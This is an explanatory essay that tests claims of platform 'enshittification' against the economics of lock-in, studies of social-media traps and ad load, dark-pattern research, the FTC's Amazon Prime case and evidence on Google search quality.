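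Plaintiffs have won hardly any federal cases since, though some have obtained settlements. A venture-backed startup is particularly hard to sue successfully because its market is new, its prices may look like an introductory offer, and recoupment may be many years away, if it happens at all. Early investors can profit without recoupment, but a court is likely to treat the lack of recoupment as a defence.

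Two of Uber's rivals sued it in the same federal court in California. In 2020 the court let Sidecar's case go forward, deciding only that its claim was plausible. The court accepted that network effects might prevent even Lyft from keeping Uber's prices down. In 2021 it rejected a claim by Flywheel, another ride-hailing company, because Flywheel had not adequately explained why Lyft could not keep those prices down.

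Wansley and Weinstein would like to abolish the recoupment requirement but see no realistic chance of that. They instead propose letting plaintiffs meet it by proving that investors counted on the company to defeat its rivals and believed that it could then recoup. A jury could infer this partly from investors' willingness to fund losses for years. But investors may also fund losses because they expect costs to fall. Without documents showing why investors funded the losses, a jury would be guessing, and the fear of lawsuits might discourage subsidies that help useful platforms get started.

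They also propose that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, make large private companies publish basic accounts. Rivals and their lenders could then see that a startup's low prices came from subsidies, and might decide to hold out. WeWork's rapid fall after it published its accounts suggests that this could work. But Uber published its losses and still listed at $82.4 billion, so disclosure may do little when investors know about the losses and hope for a monopoly.

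## Why can it pay to treat users well first and worse later?

In the simplest economic model of lock-in, the discount users get at the start equals what the firm overcharges them later. A company can therefore earn back all its early losses without leaving users worse off overall. Users lose money overall only when a market departs from that model, as most markets do.

### A discount, then a mark-up

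*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of research on switching costs and network effects, begins with a model of two identical firms and one user who needs a service in each of two periods. The firms cannot commit in advance to their second-period prices.

Suppose two firms offer a service that is worth $15 per period to a user and costs $5 per period to provide, and switching firms would cost the user $4. In the second period, a rival can't charge less than $5 without losing money, so the user's current firm can charge just under $9 and still keep the user, making a profit of almost $4. Both firms know this when the user first chooses between them, so each will lose up to $4 to win the user, and competition pushes the first-period price down to about $1.

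The user pays $1 and then $9, for a total of $10, which is what the two periods cost to provide. In general, if the costs are c₁ and c₂ and the switching cost is s, the prices are c₁ − s and c₂ + s, so s cancels out in the total. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

A user who doesn't foresee the rip-off gets the same $1 price as one who does, because the firms' foresight pushes the price down. Farrell and Klemperer also don't consider the $1 price predatory, although it is below cost.

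This user's experience meets all four conditions of the test for enshittification, yet the user lost nothing over the two periods combined. The test can therefore identify a service that started treating its users worse, but whether they lost overall also depends on what they received at the start.

### When the discount is too small

Suppose the firm promises to keep its price at $5 in the second period but makes no promise about quality, which is much harder to write into a contract. Once the user has joined, the firm fills the service with ads. The user loses $4 worth of enjoyment, which is not quite enough to make them leave, and the firm gains only $2 in advertising revenue. Since the user is now worth only $2 in future profit, competition lowers the first-period price to $3 instead of $1.

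| What the firm does later | First price | Second price | Lost quality | Total cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the price | $1 | $9 | none | $10 |
| Cuts quality | $3 | $5 | $4 | $12 |

The firm breaks even in both cases, but the user is $2 worse off when it cuts quality, and nobody receives that $2. The price promise has done harm because it replaced a price rise, which only transfers money, with a quality cut that costs the user more than the firm gains. Farrell and Klemperer cite earlier work showing that price commitments can be "worse than pointless".

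High prices can also be wasteful. In Klemperer's example, a company sells printers below cost and makes its money on ink, so people buy a fancier printer than they need and then print too little. Firms may also compete for users through marketing rather than discounts. If both firms in the two-period example spent their $4 on billboards, the user would pay $5 and then $9, and neither firm would make more profit.

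Users' naivety does matter when firms differ. Suppose one firm can guarantee its quality and charges $5 in each period, while its rival charges $3 and later fills up with ads. A user who looks only at the first price will choose the rival and end up with a total cost of $12 instead of $10. Sometimes firms lack foresight too. If someone invents a more lucrative kind of advertising after users have joined, the firm will not have given those users a discount for it.

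When a service has network effects, later users may pay for the discounts given to early ones. Suppose two messaging services are competing for 100 early users, whose choice will determine which service another 900 people join. The winner can charge each latecomer $2 more than cost, for a profit of $1,800, so each service can spend up to $18 to win each early user. If the service costs $5 per user to provide, it could charge nothing and pay each early user up to $13 to join. But Farrell and Klemperer point out that very low introductory prices can attract customers who leave as soon as the offer ends. If the firm stops at a price of zero, the early users receive $500 of the $1,800 that latecomers, who get no discount, pay above cost, and the remaining $1,300 goes to marketing or stays with the firm.

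Driving out a rival can also let a firm's later mark-up exceed its earlier discount. In the two-period example, only the rival's $5 offer keeps the second price down to $9. If the rival disappears after the user has joined, the firm can charge the full $15 that the service is worth. A user who first paid $1 then pays $16 in total for something that cost $10 to provide. Klemperer adds that new firms often find it nearly impossible to enter a market with strong network effects, which makes it easier to recoup the cost of driving a rival out. Investors who bought Uber's shares expecting a monopoly were hoping for this outcome.

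Klemperer reports that in most theoretical models switching costs raise firms' profits and reduce overall welfare. Firms with locked-in customers concentrate on exploiting them instead of competing for rivals' customers. Customers who expect to pay more later are also less attracted by a low price now, so firms have less reason to offer one. He concedes that there was little convincing evidence from real markets.

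Switching costs are hard to measure. Farrell and Klemperer cite an analysis of American households' purchases that put the average cost of switching breakfast cereals at $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Nobody is locked in to a cereal to that extent, so much of the figure presumably reflects habit, or the fact that people like the cereal they buy.

### Krugman's sudden jump

In Krugman's small model, a monopolist sells a product with network effects and can change only its price. It keeps the price low while its customer base grows, then raises it in a single jump, enough to stop growth but not enough to drive existing customers away.

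The jump makes sense because a discount during growth both brings in a customer and, through that customer, makes the product more attractive to the next one. When the firm's network is as large as it wants, the second benefit disappears and the discount no longer pays for itself. But the firm still has a reason to avoid driving customers away, since every departure makes the product less valuable to those who remain.

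Krugman accepts that real firms may change more gradually, so that customers don't notice at first, but was struck by how suddenly Uber became profitable. Uber's sudden profitability is weak support for the model, since the profits need not have come from higher fares. Krugman also goes too far in applying the argument to streaming television. Viewers gain little when strangers subscribe to the same service, and they can usually cancel within a month. Streaming services may well have started cheap and become expensive, but network effects don't obviously explain the change.

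Krugman's model also leaves out competitors. In the two-period example, competition forces firms to give their future profits to users as an early discount. A monopolist lowers the early price only as far as it must to build the network, so the discount need not match the later overcharge.

### Users who wish everyone would leave

People's willingness to stay on a network is poor evidence that they are glad it exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked the students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks in three situations:

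1. The student quits while everyone else carries on.
2. The student quits after the researchers have offered every other participating student at the university money to quit.
3. All the participating students at the university quit together.

The average answers among users were as follows.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | would need to receive $55 | would need to receive $47 |
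| Quitting when others have been offered money to quit | would need to receive $39 | would need to receive $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The drop from $55 to $39 is an ordinary network effect, since TikTok is less useful when fewer classmates are on it. The change from receiving $39 to paying $24 is more surprising. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay to have everyone quit, including themselves.

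*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between +$55 and −$24 to measure how much it hurts to be off TikTok while other students are on it. That gap is $79 for four weeks, compared with $53 for Instagram. Among users who wanted a shared shutdown, fear of missing out was the most common main reason for staying, given by 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users. Most non-users would also pay for a shared shutdown, including 83% of those not on TikTok.

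The students had reason to answer honestly. The researchers told them they might later receive a randomly chosen offer, which would go ahead only if their earlier answers showed they would accept it, so someone who exaggerated could miss a deal they wanted. The shared shutdown would happen only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies. Students placed a clearly positive value on the existence of those apps.

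The sample is a weakness because people willing to quit for a month may be unusually tired of social media. Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Also, although 60% of TikTok users would pay for a shared shutdown, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, perhaps because a month off with one's classmates is more attractive than losing the app for good. The experiment is therefore better evidence that users would welcome a shared break from TikTok than that most wish it had never existed.

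The experiment shows how much worse a platform may be able to get before users leave. A student who needs $55 to quit alone may put up with much more advertising before leaving, even if that student already wishes everyone would leave. The experiment does not show that either platform got worse, since a service could have trapped people this way from the time it became popular. Bursztyn and colleagues add that a company can gain by making life worse for people who do not use its product. For example, Apple shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles on iPhones, which makes it obvious who does not own an iPhone.

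### Why the quality falls instead of the price rising

Many platforms charge users nothing, so they have no price to raise gradually. Belleflamme argues that their market power therefore tends to result in lower quality. A dominant platform can clutter its feeds with ads, favour its own products in search results, exploit personal data more aggressively or spend too little on security.

A firm deciding how much to worsen its service cares most about the users who might leave. In the economist Michael Spence's 1975 analysis, a monopolist chooses quality to suit the *marginal* customer, who is only just willing to buy, but the total harm or benefit of a change in quality depends on how much all its customers value it.

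Suppose a video site with 1,000 users could earn an extra $1 a month per user by adding a second ad to each video. Of those users, 900 have years of playlists and will stay anyway, though each would pay $3 a month to avoid the ad. The other 100 are close to leaving for other reasons and hardly notice ads. Nobody leaves because of the second ad, so the site gains $1,000 a month while its users lose at least $2,700 a month in value.

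Users who are close to leaving can also protect those who would stay. If the 100 waverers are the ones who hate ads, and each brings in $12 a month, losing them would cost the site $1,200 a month. The extra ad would bring in only $900 from the 900 loyal users, so the site leaves it out.

Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, reach a related result about investment. They study a platform that both sells access to content and shows ads, as Netflix and the New York Times do, and prove that it invests less in the quality of its content when ads become more profitable. They make several assumptions:

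- The platform is a monopoly.
- Ads are a nuisance, and the people who care most about quality also dislike ads the most.
- Letting one more person see existing content costs nothing.
- The cost of improving content does not depend on how many people see it.

For example, a film library might have two potential viewers, a keen one who would pay $12 for access and a casual one who would pay $4. With no ads, the library earns the most by charging $12 and serving only the keen viewer. Making the films 25% better would raise that price to $15, so the library would spend up to $3 on the improvement.

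Now suppose ads earn $9 per viewer and, for simplicity, don't bother anyone. Serving only the keen viewer brings in $21, but charging $4 and serving both brings in $26. The price is now set by what the casual viewer will pay. Making the films 25% better raises that price from $4 to $5, which brings in only $2 more from the two viewers. If the improvement costs $2.50, it was worth making without ads but no longer is.

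Real platforms can offer several plans, but they face a similar problem. Better films on the cheap plan with ads make it more tempting to people who would otherwise buy the expensive plan, so the platform has to lower the expensive plan's price to keep them. In the paper's example, with one item and one ad, quality falls by about 11% as advertising revenue rises from zero. At a certain level of revenue, quality then drops to zero and the platform gives the item away to everyone. With a different spread of tastes, the fall can be smooth.

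Lower investment does not always hurt users. The keen viewer in the film example now pays $4 instead of $12, which more than makes up for the missing improvement. Ichihashi and colleagues likewise find that advertising can help or harm consumers. In one of their examples, advertising harms consumers when each ad earns little but helps them when each ad earns more, because the platform then opens its content to more people.

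The result also depends on the assumptions. If each item costs the platform money to provide, quality can rise at first as ads become more profitable and fall only later. The paper acknowledges a contrary result from an earlier model by Choi and Jeon, which treated all consumers as alike and found that platforms with both kinds of revenue favour consumers in their design. Real consumers differ, which is a reason to prefer the newer model, but few platforms face as little competition as the one it describes.

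### Belleflamme's corrections

Belleflamme uses much the same economics to correct Doctorow's story. A new platform usually attracts one group with very generous terms and earns its money from the other, and as it grows it makes sense to change which group gets the better deal. A group that loses a subsidy it no longer needs has not necessarily been abused.

Belleflamme focuses on how the total value changes. Suppose a young platform creates $8 of value a month for each user and takes $2 of it. Once the network has grown, the platform creates $14 per user and takes $7. Its share doubles from 25% to 50%, but the user keeps $7 instead of $6. Belleflamme sees a real risk of exploitation when users got a poor deal early on and the platform later extracts a lot of value.

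Belleflamme argues that a platform cannot take all the value for itself. Suppose a network has 1,000 members and is worth one cent a month to each of them for every member, or $10. If the platform takes $9 of that from each member and 300 people leave, membership is worth only $7 to the remaining 700. They are now paying more than they get, so they leave too. A platform that understands this will take well under the full $10.

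Belleflamme also explains how a price war like the one in Chinese food delivery can make a service worse. Platforms may spend less on service quality and working conditions. If couriers leave, deliveries slow down and customers leave too, which makes the work less attractive to the remaining couriers. Caixin Global's *China's tech price wars demand a smarter referee* (2025) describes how JD, Meituan, Alibaba and Ele.me spent heavily in the summer of 2025 to keep existing users, until regulators intervened.

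This can make service worse, but it is a doubtful example of enshittification. Diners who can easily order through another app are not locked in, and a company that loses money by cutting quality has not gained from the decline. The term fits restaurants better if they cannot afford to drop any of the big apps. The Chinese price war therefore probably meets the four-part test for restaurants but not for diners.

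### When theory predicts no decline

If the user in the two-period example could switch for free, the firm could charge no more than $5 in the second period, and neither firm would have a reason to offer a discount in the first. Compatibility has a similar effect on networks. People can change email providers and still write to everyone they know, so they don't have to stay with one company to keep their contacts. Enforceable promises would also stop firms from treating users well first and worse later, provided the promises cover quality as well as price.

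A firm may treat existing customers well because it needs new ones and has to give everyone the same terms. Suppose it has 100 locked-in customers who would each pay $9 for a service that costs $5 to provide. Charging $9 earns a $400 profit this year but attracts no new customers. Charging $5 earns no profit this year but attracts all the newcomers, each of whom will bring in $4 of profit next year. If there are 300 newcomers, they will bring in $1,200, which is more than the $400 forgone, so the firm charges $5. If there are only 50, they will bring in $200, so it charges $9. The same firm can therefore keep its price low while its market is growing and raise it when growth slows, even if its managers are no greedier than before.

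Klemperer points out that when the big firm raises its price, smaller rivals can undercut it and win new customers. Large market shares therefore tend to shrink. But undercutting works less well where network effects are strong, because new customers want to join the network everyone else is on.

Even a dominant network may lose its lead if it treats users too badly. In Zhang's (2025) model in *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content*, the larger of two platforms can carry more ads than its rival and stay ahead, but only up to a limit. That limit is lower if the users who care most about quality also post the best material, because they leave first. Akerlof, Holden and Rayo (2018), in *Network Externalities and Market Dominance*, argue that a dominant firm's position is fragile because it depends on what customers expect each other to do, so the firm keeps raising quality and holding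 prices down.

Customers' expectations can also protect a complacent firm. Klemperer describes a company, such as Microsoft, that everyone believes could offer the best product if it had to. Customers stay because they expect it to win back any group it loses, so it may never need to make the better product. A dominant platform therefore has to keep its users happy only if they think other users might leave.

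## How do growth targets turn into dark patterns?

A growth target can lead to dark patterns even if nobody at the company means to deceive anyone. Attic, the invented marketplace, needs to raise its revenue per buyer by a third this year. Its managers split this among three teams, asking for increases of 12% from search, 10% from seller services and 8% from checkout, which compound to 33%.

The checkout team sells Attic Plus, a delivery club that costs $8 a month. Buyers join by ticking a box on the checkout page. The team tests a new version of the page with the box already ticked, showing each version to 100,000 randomly chosen buyers over two weeks. The old page brings in 4,000 members and the new one 6,000, so the team adopts the new page for everyone.

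Suppose the extra 2,000 people didn't notice the box, and each pays for three months on average before cancelling. Attic collects $48,000 from them. If a buyer normally brings in $60 a year, Attic loses the same amount within a year if 800 of the 2,000 are annoyed enough to shop elsewhere. But they leave months after the test has ended, so the checkout team's figures don't include them. If Attic has nearly all the country's sellers, perhaps only 100 will leave, and the trick makes money even after that loss.

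The number of sign-ups also isn't enough to tell why people signed up. *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (Dickinson, 2026) gives the example of a test in which swapping the "yes" and "no" buttons gets more people to join a mailing list because some click the wrong one. A designer who looks only at the total will think the new layout is better.

Longer tests would catch some of these harms, but they are unusual. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang et al., 2024) reports that many companies' experiments last days or weeks because resources are limited and managers want quick results. Many firms call a test "long-run" once it has reached statistical significance, even if users are still changing their habits.

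### Where the techniques came from

Dark patterns draw on old-fashioned retail deception, such as closing-down sales at shops that never close, and on psychology. In one experiment, people wrote down the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay for a bottle of wine. Their answers varied about threefold depending on the digits.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued in their book *Nudge* that governments and employers could use such findings for people's own good, for instance by setting sensible defaults. Defaults can strongly affect what people choose. In one comparison of organ donation, the consent rate was 12% in Germany, where people had to opt in, and 99.98% in Austria, where they had to opt out. A pre-ticked box for a delivery club relies on the same tendency to leave defaults unchanged.

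The third ingredient was *growth hacking*, the use of design, programming and marketing to gain users cheaply. When the email service Hotmail launched in 1996, it added a line to every outgoing message inviting the recipient to open a free account. Later growth hacks were more deceptive. Some companies obtained users' address books and sent invitations that appeared to come from those users. LinkedIn used this practice between 2011 and 2014 and settled a class action over it.

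Once a service had most of the users it was going to get, its growth team could use the same skills to earn more from them. A/B testing made this much easier. A team might expect from psychology that a countdown timer will hurry buyers, and it can then test whether a five-minute timer works better than a fifteen-minute one.

### What long experiments found

Google has measured one delayed cost of showing too many ads, which is that users learn to ignore them. Its researchers call this "ads blindness", and it loses Google money because Google earns money when people click on the ads among its search results. Suppose a results page has four ads and users click on each one 2% of the time, which makes eight clicks for every 100 pages. A fifth ad raises the total to ten at first, but if users grow warier and the rate falls to 1.5%, the total drops to 7.5. A two-week test would favour the fifth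 ad even though it eventually reduces clicks.

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) separated this learning from the immediate effect of a change. For about three months, one group of users saw the changed ads while another saw the usual ones. Then both groups saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier.

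To track the learning as it happened, the researchers also showed the changed ads to a fresh sample of users each day. That day's sample and the long-term group saw the same ads, but only the long-term group was used to them.

The researchers found that users clicked less after seeing poor ads and more after seeing good ones. Google changed its ad rankings in 2011 to account for this. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this cut was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figure. The summary of their full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, is a little more cautious, suggesting that fewer ads online could have a "neutral, or even positive" effect on business. All three worked on Google's search ads, so they had some reason to present the result favourably. Still, a company is unlikely to halve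 its ads if it expects to lose a lot of money.

The music service Pandora ran a much longer experiment, from June 2014 to April 2016. Goli and colleagues analysed the results for almost 35 million listeners. Pandora varied the number of ad breaks (three, four or six an hour) and the average number of ads in each (one, one and a half or two). It gave each of the nine combinations to 1% of its listeners and compared them with a further 10% who had the usual arrangement. The busiest schedule allowed for four times as many ads per hour as the lightest but produced only 84% more, because the experiment changed the ads only in the mobile app and Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser to fill a slot.

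| Schedule | Ads per hour | Listening in the final month | Total ads heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 2.7 | 101.8 | 77 |
| Usual | 3.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Busiest | 5.0 | 97.1 | 134 |

In the last two columns, the usual schedule equals 100. The total for ads heard is a rough estimate made by multiplying ads per hour by the amount of listening.

On Pandora, each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. Only 18% of the decline came from shorter listening on the days people used the service, and the rest came from people listening on fewer days or quitting. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. Over that time, the reduction in listening caused by 1% more advertising grew from about 0.02% to 0.07%, so a test lasting a month or two could have missed two-thirds of the loss.

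But even the full loss was small. Listeners on the schedule with the most ads listened less, yet still heard about a third more ads in total than those on the usual schedule. More ads also led more people to pay $4.99 a month for the ad-free version. Under their agreement with Pandora, the researchers did not discuss what the company should do, but these figures alone gave it no obvious reason to cut its ads.

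Long experiments can also help a company earn more at users' expense. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* used a later Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, to study giving different listeners different numbers of ads. Goli and colleagues report that this could raise subscription profits without reducing advertising profits, but might leave listeners worse off.

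Google and Pandora both found effects that a short test would have missed. Google's findings gave it a reason for restraint, because users' later behaviour substantially reduced its revenue. Restraint is less likely to be profitable when users have no alternative service, however long the experiment lasts.

### Do users mind the ads?

More ads do not necessarily make users much worse off. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no ads to a random 0.5% of its users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 53,166 people in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw the normal ads. The researchers offered each person money to give up Facebook for a month and carried out a small random selection of the choices to keep the answers honest.

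The typical user without ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook, and the typical user with ads wanted $31.04. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the study was large enough that it would probably have detected a gap of $3.18 or more. People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but the researchers point out that this may be because ads send people to other websites. They also cite a search engine experiment in which people who saw more ads were more satisfied.

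Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, and a fifth had done so during the research. More importantly, the study surveyed only people who had used Facebook in the past month, so it missed anyone the ads had already driven away. It also compared Facebook's normal level of advertising with almost none, so it cannot show what would happen if Facebook doubled its ads.

An unwanted subscription is harder to defend than an extra ad. Some ads are useful, and people can ignore many of the rest, so not every extra ad is a serious harm.

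### How well dark patterns work

Dickinson summarises experiments by Luguri and Strahilevitz, who found that even mild dark patterns made people significantly more likely to accept a dubious service. Less educated participants were especially susceptible. Hiding information, asking trick questions and putting obstacles in people's way worked particularly well.

Aggressive dark patterns can provoke a strong backlash. A company that tests both aggressive and mild versions may therefore settle on the mild ones, which raise sales without attracting many complaints. Users are also less likely to notice them.

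Estimates of the prevalence of dark patterns range from about 11% to 97%, largely because researchers look at different services and count different things. In 2019, Mathur and colleagues used software to search about 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 examples on more than 1,200 of them, or roughly 11%. Only 183 sites used outright deception. On 140 sites, the offer was still available after a countdown timer had run out. The researchers also found 22 outside companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns. The software could detect only the kinds of patterns it was designed to find, so the true total was probably higher.

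In 2024, an international network of consumer protection agencies checked 642 subscription services. According to the National Law Review's *We Don't Use Dark Patterns!?*, nearly 76% used at least one dark pattern and 67% used more than one. The most common was giving customers no way to turn off automatic renewal. Subscription services have an unusually strong incentive to make leaving difficult, so the result is weak evidence about websites in general.

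Broader definitions produce even higher figures. In a 2020 study, Geronimo and colleagues found dark patterns in 95% of 240 popular apps, with an average of seven per app. They counted any design that seemed to benefit "the system instead of the user". As Dickinson points out, that is a poor test for free apps, which have to show ads or collect data to pay for themselves. In a 2024 review of 1,010 websites and apps, privacy regulators reported dark patterns in 97%, but they counted privacy policies that were too long or full of jargon, which may well be bad for users without being tricks.

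Counting services with "at least one" dark pattern also inflates the result. Suppose reviewers check each service for 20 dark patterns, and each pattern has a 10% chance of appearing. If the patterns occur independently, 88% of services will have at least one, although the average service has only two.

*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar, 2021) argues that researchers should go beyond collecting designs they dislike and base their measurements on clear ideas of what makes a design wrong. For a subscription, one such measure would be the number of people who pay without knowing it, which Amazon had estimated for its own customers.

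### Amazon Prime

In June 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over its Prime membership program, which cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year and brought in $25 billion a year in fees. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by its number of subscribers. That measure counted customers who joined by accident the same as those who wanted to join.

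Most of what is known about Amazon Prime's sign-up process comes from the FTC's allegations. Before customers could place an order, Amazon showed them a page offering a free trial of Prime. Clicking an orange button at the bottom right that read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" started the trial, even if the customer then abandoned their order. To refuse, customers had to click a less noticeable blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price and the automatic renewal were in small print at the bottom of the page.

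In one version of the checkout, Amazon preselected free same-day delivery with a Prime trial. The final order total left out the cost of Prime because the first charge came after 30 days. People who wanted only Prime Video, the cheaper streaming service, could end up with a full Prime membership unless they found a small "Change" button.

Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, while cancelling online took at least six, over four pages with fifteen options. Staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", which the FTC compared to Homer's epic about a long and arduous war. To reach it, customers had to find the eleventh link in the third column of a menu, then open another menu and click "End Membership", which only took them to the start of the process. Customers could join through a Fire TV but could not cancel on it.

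Amazon used Iliad from 2016 until about April 2023, shortly before the FTC sued. Prime cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced it, according to internal documents obtained by Insider and reported in Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*. The figure doesn't show how many people decided to keep Prime and how many gave up trying to cancel.

#### What Amazon knew

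Amazon's staff had studied accidental Prime sign-ups for years. In 2018 Neil Lindsay, the executive then in charge of Prime, ordered a "deep dive" into them. In early 2019 Amazon surveyed people who had cancelled, and some said they had never meant to join. In September 2020 it estimated how many subscribers did not know they had Prime. The FTC's public complaint leaves the survey figure and the estimate blank.

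The FTC alleged that at a meeting in June 2019, the executive Russell Grandinetti told staff not to address accidental sign-ups unless they could do it without losing subscribers. That was nearly impossible, because the subscriber count included people who had joined by accident. A draft memo from late 2020 described techniques "designed to mislead or trick users". In December 2020, executives reversed changes that would have reduced accidental sign-ups. According to an internal document, making the process clearer would cause a "shock" to business performance.

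Some employees objected. One wrote to Jamil Ghani, a vice-president responsible for Prime, that Amazon celebrated small design changes while "not even telling customers what they are signing up for". The FTC later quoted other internal remarks, including that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and that unwanted subscriptions were "an unspoken cancer".

Attic's checkout team could claim that it never asked why sign-ups had risen. If the FTC's account is right, Amazon did ask, and its executives kept the designs because acting on the answer would have cost the company money. More research or longer tests would not have solved that problem.

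#### The settlement

On 17 September 2025, just before the FTC's case against Amazon went to trial, Judge John Chun ruled that the company had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before telling them all of Prime's terms. Courthouse News' *Judge deals Amazon costly defeat ahead of FTC trial* (2025) reports that he wrote "no reasonable jury could find in favor of Amazon" on that point. He did not rule on whether cancelling was simple, leaving that question for the trial. Amazon had called the FTC's claims "false on the facts" in 2023.

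Amazon settled on 25 September, days into the trial and before the jury reached a verdict. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and up to $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted sign-ups or difficulties in cancelling had affected 35 million people, so the refunds average at most about $43 each, or nearly three months of Prime. Amazon also had to add a clear button for refusing Prime, state the price and renewal terms prominently, and let people cancel the same way they had joined.

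Neither Amazon nor its executives admitted guilt. In Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), an Amazon spokesperson said the company worked "incredibly hard" to make joining and cancelling clear and simple. Lina Khan, who had led the FTC when it sued, called the settlement a "drop in the bucket", according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). Amazon took in $2.5 billion in sales every 33 hours, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*. Prime's fees are a fairer comparison. The settlement equalled about five weeks of them, which is substantial, but Iliad alone had lasted nearly seven years.

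Prime is a good example of a firm choosing a design that hurt some of its customers and gaining from it, but a less typical example of lock-in. Many members stayed because they valued Prime, and some of the people the design harmed stayed because they didn't know they were members. For those who tried to leave, Iliad was a switching cost that Amazon had created.

A subscriber target was enough to give Amazon, a large, established company, a reason to keep people paying for something they had not meant to buy. Its early venture investors had little to do with this, as the company had gone public in 1997, almost two decades before Iliad began.

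## What do the records of Google, Amazon and Facebook show?

Many of Doctorow's examples come from Google, Amazon and Facebook, and lawsuits have revealed an unusual amount about how these companies made decisions. There is stronger evidence that they squeezed advertisers, sellers and publishers than that they made their services worse for ordinary users.

### Did Google's search results get worse?

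In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then students at Stanford, described their new search engine, Google, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". When they searched for "cellular phone", Google's top result was a study of how phones distract drivers. They wrote that a company that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. Google started selling ads in 2000.

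Much of what is known about Google's later decisions comes from an antitrust case that the US government and most of the states brought in 2020. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. Google handled nearly 90% of American searches. In 2021 it paid Apple, Samsung and others $26.3 billion, mostly to be the default search engine on their devices and browsers. Mehta also called Google the industry's highest-quality search engine.

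In 2020 Google tested the effect of worse search results. For about three months it weakened parts of its ranking system, enough to lower quality by one point on an internal scale based on human ratings. That is about twice the drop that removing Wikipedia from Google would cause. With this drop in quality, search revenue fell by only 0.66% to 0.99%.

Mehta took this as evidence of monopoly power, because a company with strong rivals could not let its product get that much worse without losing customers. But he overstated the result when he wrote later in the opinion that Google "would not lose search revenue". Google's search business, including ads on services such as Gmail and Maps, took in more than $162 billion in 2022, and 1% of that is $1.6 billion. Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, testified that a much larger drop in quality might drive away far more users.

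Ryan Moulton, a Google engineer who says he set up the experiments, thinks the judge mistook big numbers for small ones. In posts from May 2025 collected by Search Engine Roundtable, he wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse. He added that the quality scale is noisy enough to make the link between quality and use look weaker than it is. Short-term and long-term measures of use can even move in opposite directions, since someone who gets a bad result may search again today but use Google less next year.

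Moulton is right that three months may be too short. At Pandora, the full effect of extra ads took more than a year to appear. But even if the eventual loss were three times as large, it would be modest for such a big drop in quality. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that Google could get away with worse results, but it does not show that Google made its results worse for everyone or would have earned more by doing so.

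The technology writer Ed Zitron argued in *The Man Who Killed Google Search* (2024) that Google did choose growth over quality. He relied on emails from early 2019 that came out in the case. Google's advertising side feared missing its revenue target and wanted more searches. Ben Gomes, then the head of search, complained that his team was "getting too close to the money". Zitron suggested that Google then relaxed its defences against spam, a claim Google called "baseless speculation". Moulton says that search staff do not see revenue figures. The emails show that commercial pressure reached Gomes anyway, but they do not show that anyone made the results worse in response.

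*Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), a German study by Janek Bevendorff and colleagues, tracked the results of 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the high-ranking pages earned commission from links to shops, though few review pages on the web do. Higher-ranked pages also tended to have simpler, more repetitive text. Google's updates reduced spam for a while, until spammers adapted.

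Google replied that product reviews are a small part of searches, and that the study itself had found Google improving and outperforming its rivals. Both points are fair. The study also covers only one year, too short a period to show whether Google is worse than it was in 2010. Outsiders wrote the junk, and if Google was trying to keep it out and failing, its results could have declined without meeting the test for enshittification.

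Google, however, said in a court brief that its results had improved continuously for 25 years and that it set a target each year for raising its quality score, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve* (2024). Google designed the score and employs the raters, so this evidence is not independent. But the district court's opinion describes one case in which Google responded to competition from Bing. In 2017 Google found that Bing delivered its first result sooner 98% of the time, by about 0.3 seconds, and started a successful project to speed up its own pages.

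Moulton offers another explanation for the complaints. He says people expect more from search than they used to, while the market for writing good web pages has "basically disappeared". If so, users could be less satisfied even though Google has become better at ranking the pages that exist.

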